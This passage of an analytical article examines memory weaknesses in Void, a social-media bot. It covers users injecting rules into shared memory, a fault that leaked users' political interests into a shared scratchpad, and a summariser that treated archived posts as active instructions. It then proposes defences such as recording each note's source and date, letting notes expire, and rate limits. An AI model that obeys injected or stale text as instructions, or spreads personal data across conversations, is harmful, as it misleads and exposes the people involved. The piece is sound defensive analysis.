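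Most of these rules seem harmless or even sensible, and Pfiffer may have approved of them, but they show a gap in the design. A rule about when to leave a conversation changes a bot's behaviour as much as a line about its personality, and a hostile user could try to add one in the same way. The published instructions forbid outsiders to change the persona, but they rely on the model to recognise and refuse such requests. A stronger design would have ordinary software reject any change to shared rules that didn't come from the administrator's account.

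The separation between people's notes also broke down without any attack. Void's shared scratchpad wasn't supposed to hold information about particular users, but it had entries on about 30, some including their political interests. A heading in the scratchpad labels these entries as failures. *Letta Dynamic Block Loading Issue* describes the fault behind such failures. Void's software had attached a person's note, but the function for writing to the note couldn't find it. Void then apparently saved the information in the scratchpad, the only place it could write to. A bot with separate notes should discard what it can't file correctly, since losing a detail about someone's interests does much less harm than putting it in every conversation.

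Another shared list names accounts that Void should treat as bots. It includes an account that other users had described as "low quality", and a complaint about another account, along with the name of the person who complained. Under one of Void's rules, only the administrator can change this list, though these entries may be older than the rule. Void's standing knowledge thus came to include some users' opinions of a person who may never have spoken to it.

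A bot can also mistake old text for current instructions. When a conversation grows too long for the context, Void's software has a model summarise it. The code page, *void*, reports that this model sometimes treated archived material as active instructions, so old posts could "accidentally hijack current responses". Pfiffer added a prompt that tells the summarising model not to do this. The prompt probably helps, but it relies on a model following one piece of text over another, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

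If an attack gets into a system's memory, a summary will preserve it, and clearing the memory also deletes everything useful, according to an argument Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. An operator can reduce that loss by saving each note with its source and date. If a stranger turns out to be hostile, the operator can then delete everything from that account and keep the rest. Notes could also expire after a few weeks unless a person approves them.

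Void has an optional setting that clears its conversation history after every reply. This keeps a hostile exchange from affecting the next one, though a false claim already saved as a note would presumably survive. Clearing the history can also erase a correction as soon as the bot has replied to it, so the person who made it may have to explain again.

Abuse can also be harder to stop when the bot has no memory, because it can't recognise a campaign like the one against Will Stancil. The operator can solve this without letting the model keep any text. Ordinary software can count how often each account calls the bot and how often a particular person is the target, and refuse requests above a limit. These counts can't contain false claims or hidden instructions, but a crowd could still deliberately reach the limit to stop the bot from answering fair questions about a politician.
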